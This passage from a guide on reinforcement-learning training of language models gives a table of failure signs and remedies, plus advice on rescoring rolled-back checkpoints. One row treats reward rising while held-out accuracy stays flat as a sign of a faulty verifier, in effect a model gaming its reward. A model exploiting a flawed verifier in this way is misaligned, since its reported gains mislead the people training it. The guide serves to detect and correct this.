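| Missing samples, failed requests or a jump in unreadable answers | Pause, repair the fault and leave those rounds out of the diagnosis |
| Pass@k barely above pass@1 | Change the sampler or the problems |
| Best-of-k far below pass@k, or reward rising while held-out pass@1 stays flat | Retest the verifier, then repair or replace it |
| Best-of-k well above pass@1 after a block of rounds | Check the training software, then try more data or a different learning rate |
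| Pass@1 rising while pass@k falls | Save the current model and act to keep the answers varied |
| Pass@1 clearly below its best value on two checks in a row | Roll back to the best checkpoint and change something before continuing |
| No gain over several rounds, and none from swapping the verifier, the samples or both | Stop |

The checkpoint chosen for a rollback should be scored again, because the highest of many noisy scores is usually partly luck. When Lin simulated early stopping on the logs of finished REINFORCE runs and counted the highest score before each stop, the 7B model appeared to reach 34%. When Lin actually ran a slightly different early-stopping rule, the model ended at 22%. For the same reason, the final test of the model should use problems that weren't used to choose the checkpoint.
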